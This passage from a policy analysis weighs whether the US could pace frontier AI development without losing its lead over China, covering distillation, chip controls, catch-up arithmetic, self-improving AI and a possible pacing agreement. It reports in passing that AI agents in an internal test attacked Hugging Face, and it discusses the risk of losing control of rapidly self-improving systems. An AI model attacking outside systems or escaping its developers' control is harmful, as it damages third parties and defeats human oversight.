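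The gap would look much smaller than it was to everyone outside the companies. If Chinese developers learn only from released models, then after six months without a new American release, the catch-up formula with h at 0.5 puts Chinese models 1.7 months behind the best released American model but 7.7 months behind the best unreleased one. The public would see China almost catching up while the US lead was growing. Kimi K3 alarmed Washington when the apparent gap was much less misleading, so delayed release might be hard to sustain politically.

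Delaying releases gives testers more time, but it also faces a safety objection, because AI capabilities keep growing inside the companies and outsiders know less about them. ChinaTalk itself says that delaying releases is not pacing. Delay would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The attack on Hugging Face likewise came from agents in an internal test, not from a product on sale.

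Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees would address the secrecy, and requiring companies to wait before using new models in their own research would address some of the growth. Delayed release therefore makes more sense alongside these measures than as a replacement for them. ChinaTalk also thinks it could be paired with limits on compute, since the two would have opposite effects on the US lead.

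US companies would lose income while they waited. ChinaTalk expects this to hurt them but doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese companies. Customers could keep using the best American models already on the market, at least until Chinese models caught up.

### How much do Chinese developers depend on the US?

The new restrictions on distillation and rented chips are the first real test of how Chinese developers cope without American help. Reuters reported in late November that Zhipu had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

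This suggests that distillation still matters even to a strong Chinese developer, which supports the water-skier comparison. But that week Zhipu also released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, it will be good evidence that Chinese developers can make considerable progress on their own.

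Losing chips may have a larger effect. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually goes six months between major releases, but that this could stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. If each release brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance at half speed or less. The slowdown would be smaller if it put a year's worth of improvements into each new model. Moonshot has also said that K3's gains came from design changes, not distillation, so by its own account losing chips is the more serious problem.

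Measures against distillation probably take effect sooner than limits on rented chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that they work faster because they disrupt post-training for intermediate releases. Limits on rented chips mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. A US slowdown would probably have an effect similar to that of measures against distillation. Chinese developers would soon run short of better examples for post-training, but could keep pre-training larger models if they had the chips.

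Rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Losing both would leave Chinese developers with about 55% of their compute. Based on the institute's estimate of how much lead a doubling of compute provides, they would fall another 2.8 months behind. That would nearly offset the lead US developers would lose by giving up half their own compute.

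These accounts are mostly anonymous, the delays they describe have only just begun, and companies that want the rules eased have a reason to complain. Still, the accounts suggest that China's pace depends at least partly on what the United States does.

### Does the lead limit how much the US can slow down?

Amodei's condition is that the democracies not slow down by more than their lead. This is right if China's progress doesn't depend on US progress, because a lead of 6.5 months would then allow a delay of at most 6.5 months.

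If Chinese developers depend partly on American models, the limit is looser and depends on how US developers spread out the delay. With h at 0.5, China would draw level nine months after a full stop. If US developers instead worked at a quarter of their normal speed, China would draw level after about 14 months, by which time US developers would have given up 10.7 months of progress. If they worked at half speed for two years, they would give up a year of progress and still be a month ahead. A gradual slowdown therefore leaves more time for safety work than a sudden stop.

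However, no government would be comfortable with a one-month lead when the measurements are uncertain by more than a month. To stay at least three months ahead, the US could work at half speed for up to seven months if China advances entirely on its own, ten months if h is 0.5, and 16 months if h is 0.2. US developers would give up between 3.5 and eight months of progress.

So Amodei's rule is too strict as a description of what would happen, but about right as a guide to policy. The year or two he hopes to gain is more than the present lead safely allows. With h at 0.5, halving what China gains by following would let the US stay at half speed for 20 months instead of 10 before its lead fell to three months. That supports his view that the US should protect its lead before slowing down for long, but it doesn't mean the US has to wait for a larger lead before slowing down for a few months.

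Qian adds that China's supposed advantages in talent and electricity would not change progress at the frontier much during a slowdown of this length.

### Could self-improving AI make a short lead decisive?

All these calculations assume that AI progress stays fairly steady. If AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, a gap of a few months could become very large or disappear very quickly. This possibility is the most serious objection to the US slowing down alone.

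AI Futures Project modeled an extreme case in which AI provides a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people in the field. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the researchers still need compute for their experiments. But at that speed, 6.5 months of normal progress takes about eight days.

A Chinese developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be slower, advancing about six times as fast as normal if research speed grows with the square root of compute. It could still close a 6.5-month gap in little more than five weeks if US developers kept to today's normal speed. These figures are not predictions, but they show that US developers who held to that pace might have very little time to react.

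Chinese models are also strong in one of the skills this would require. AI research is mostly software work, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have followed US developers most closely in programming by AI agents. MiniMax and Alibaba both concentrated on this skill in the campaigns Anthropic described.

But the United States will probably reach this stage first, and has much more compute with which to exploit it. China would overtake the United States this way only if US developers held back at the threshold for longer than their lead and then failed to respond. Slowing down would be dangerous unless the US government watched Chinese progress closely and decided in advance what would make it lift the limits.

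The objection also depends on the winner staying in control of its AI. Amodei and others want to slow down at this stage because they doubt that anyone could control systems that improve so fast. If they are right, the country that builds such systems first may do itself great harm, and its lead won't protect it. Someone who thinks control will be fairly easy has a much better reason to keep racing.

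Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build others. How much progress this would lose depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it makes research 20% faster, a three-month wait loses about 0.6 months of progress. If it doubles the speed, the wait loses three months, and if it makes research five times as fast, a full year. The rule would slow developers only a little today but a great deal in a runaway process, when the extra time would also be most valuable for safety.

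### What if China gets more chips?

China is short of AI chips now, but AI Futures Project expects it to make significant numbers of good ones by the early 2030s if the US enforces its export controls as poorly as it has in the past, or by the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The group accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI come only in the 2030s.

Recent reports suggest China still has serious production problems. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have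 large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and many H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. These reserves could help China through a shortage of a year or so.

China could narrow the gap without better factories, for example by pooling its computing power. In AI Futures Project's scenario, Beijing brings a tenth of the world's AI compute into a single national project, while the leading US company has 15 to 20%. That US advantage of 1.5 to two times is far smaller than today's 16-fold advantage of US developers over Chinese ones, and by the Institute for Progress's figures it would give the US a lead of only 1.9 to 3.3 months. The scenario had China starting to pool compute in 2026, but late that year Moonshot was looking for computing power in Europe on its own, which suggests that no national project was supplying it.

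A US slowdown of a few months would probably end before any of this changed the result. A slowdown lasting several years would be riskier, and the same limits would be riskier in the 2030s than now. Chips are therefore a good reason to set an end date and review the limits regularly, but also a reason not to delay a slowdown until AI is more dangerous.

Measures against distillation have a related drawback, since they may push Chinese developers toward more original work. The Hindustan Times suggests that American companies could regret closing off access for this reason. In the catch-up formula, a country that follows less but moves faster on its own is a greater threat to a leader that slows down. If China's own speed, h, rose above 0.5, it would eventually overtake a United States working at half speed.

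AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares Chinese AI developers with the Soviet chip industry, whose engineers were ordered to copy American chips exactly. According to Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, this kept the Soviet industry permanently behind the American one. Chinese AI developers do far more original work than the Soviet engineers did, but the comparison shows that a rival's copying can help the leader as well as hurt it.

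### Would a slowdown be hard to end?

A temporary limit can become permanent. Officials risk their reputations if they approve a dangerous model, but few people notice the lost benefits when officials delay a model. New dangers will probably appear during any slowdown, and each could justify an extension. The longer the limits last, the more likely China is to catch up.

China's own experience suggests that a regulatory slowdown can be temporary. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. The long delays ended, and what had effectively been licensing became more like registration. But companies still spend many staff hours on the required tests, most of which cover political and social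 content.

In the United States, the June 2026 ban on two Anthropic models was also short, and Anthropic set an end date for its own delay. Neither is a good test of an industry-wide limit, which would involve more companies and political interests.

Lawmakers could make a slowdown easier to end by having the limits expire unless Congress renewed them. They could also set conditions for lifting the limits early, such as a Chinese model coming within three months of the American frontier on independent tests. That would require an agreed way to measure the gap, which would be hard to write given Lambert's doubts about measuring the frontier. A limit on research compute would be easier to check and reverse than a general order to slow down. If companies kept buying chips to serve customers, as Parrack proposes, they could move that compute back to research fairly quickly.

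AI Futures Project defines pacing more narrowly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the term means controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a specified level of capability, so weaker AI is unaffected. The group thinks the government could require this today with "essentially no further preparation". Lifting the requirement may be harder, because governments often find it easier to impose a restriction in an emergency than to agree that the danger has passed.

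### What would an agreement with China add?

An agreement with China would remove most of the limit on how long the US could slow down. If the US halved its speed and China simultaneously halved both its own progress and the rate at which it adopts US advances, the gap would stay at 6.5 months of normal progress for as long as both countries complied. US developers could then gain the year or two that Amodei wants without having to assume that China depends on US advances.

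An agreement would also reduce dangers that the US can't control by itself. A slowdown by American companies may not protect anyone if a Chinese company loses control of a powerful system. ChinaTalk's hosts cite a forecast that China will have a model as capable as Mythos Preview by February 2027. China would then face some of the questions about cyberattacks that alarmed Washington.

Beijing's reaction is hard to predict. Sheehan thinks Beijing has the institutions to respond smoothly if it comes to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat like political dissent. The delays of 2023 show that Beijing will slow its companies when it fears losing control. But those delays held up releases more than research, and the government was protecting its control over information, not trying to reassure the United States.

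An agreement may look unattractive to China because the US would stay ahead if both countries slowed down by the same amount. Chinese leaders would be accepting second place for the length of the deal, while American export controls continued to restrict their supply of chips. They might want relief from those controls in return, which would reduce the advantage that makes it safe for the US to slow down. Sinocism's *Sharp China*, a podcast about Chinese politics, argued in September that a pacing deal was unlikely to succeed and called Amodei's plan for making China comply misguided.

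Anthropic thinks the US is most likely to win China's cooperation on safety if it has a strong lead. This is plausible, since a country that can't win by racing has more reason to negotiate. But a large lead may also convince Chinese leaders that the US wants to make its advantage permanent.

Verification would also be difficult. Large data centers are hard to hide, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and a company could claim that chips training a model were serving customers. Cheating would matter more in a long agreement than in a short one. If one side secretly worked at normal speed for six months while the other worked at half speed, it would gain about three months on the other, even without any breakthrough.

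The case for waiting for an agreement with China depends largely on the belief that China would otherwise overtake the US. mtslive's *America First* questions that belief and asks whether the US could pace AI on its own. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the US may not need a deal in order to regulate. The evidence supports this view for modest safety rules and a slowdown of several months. A slowdown of a year or more would require either China's cooperation or much better US control over what Chinese developers can copy and buy.
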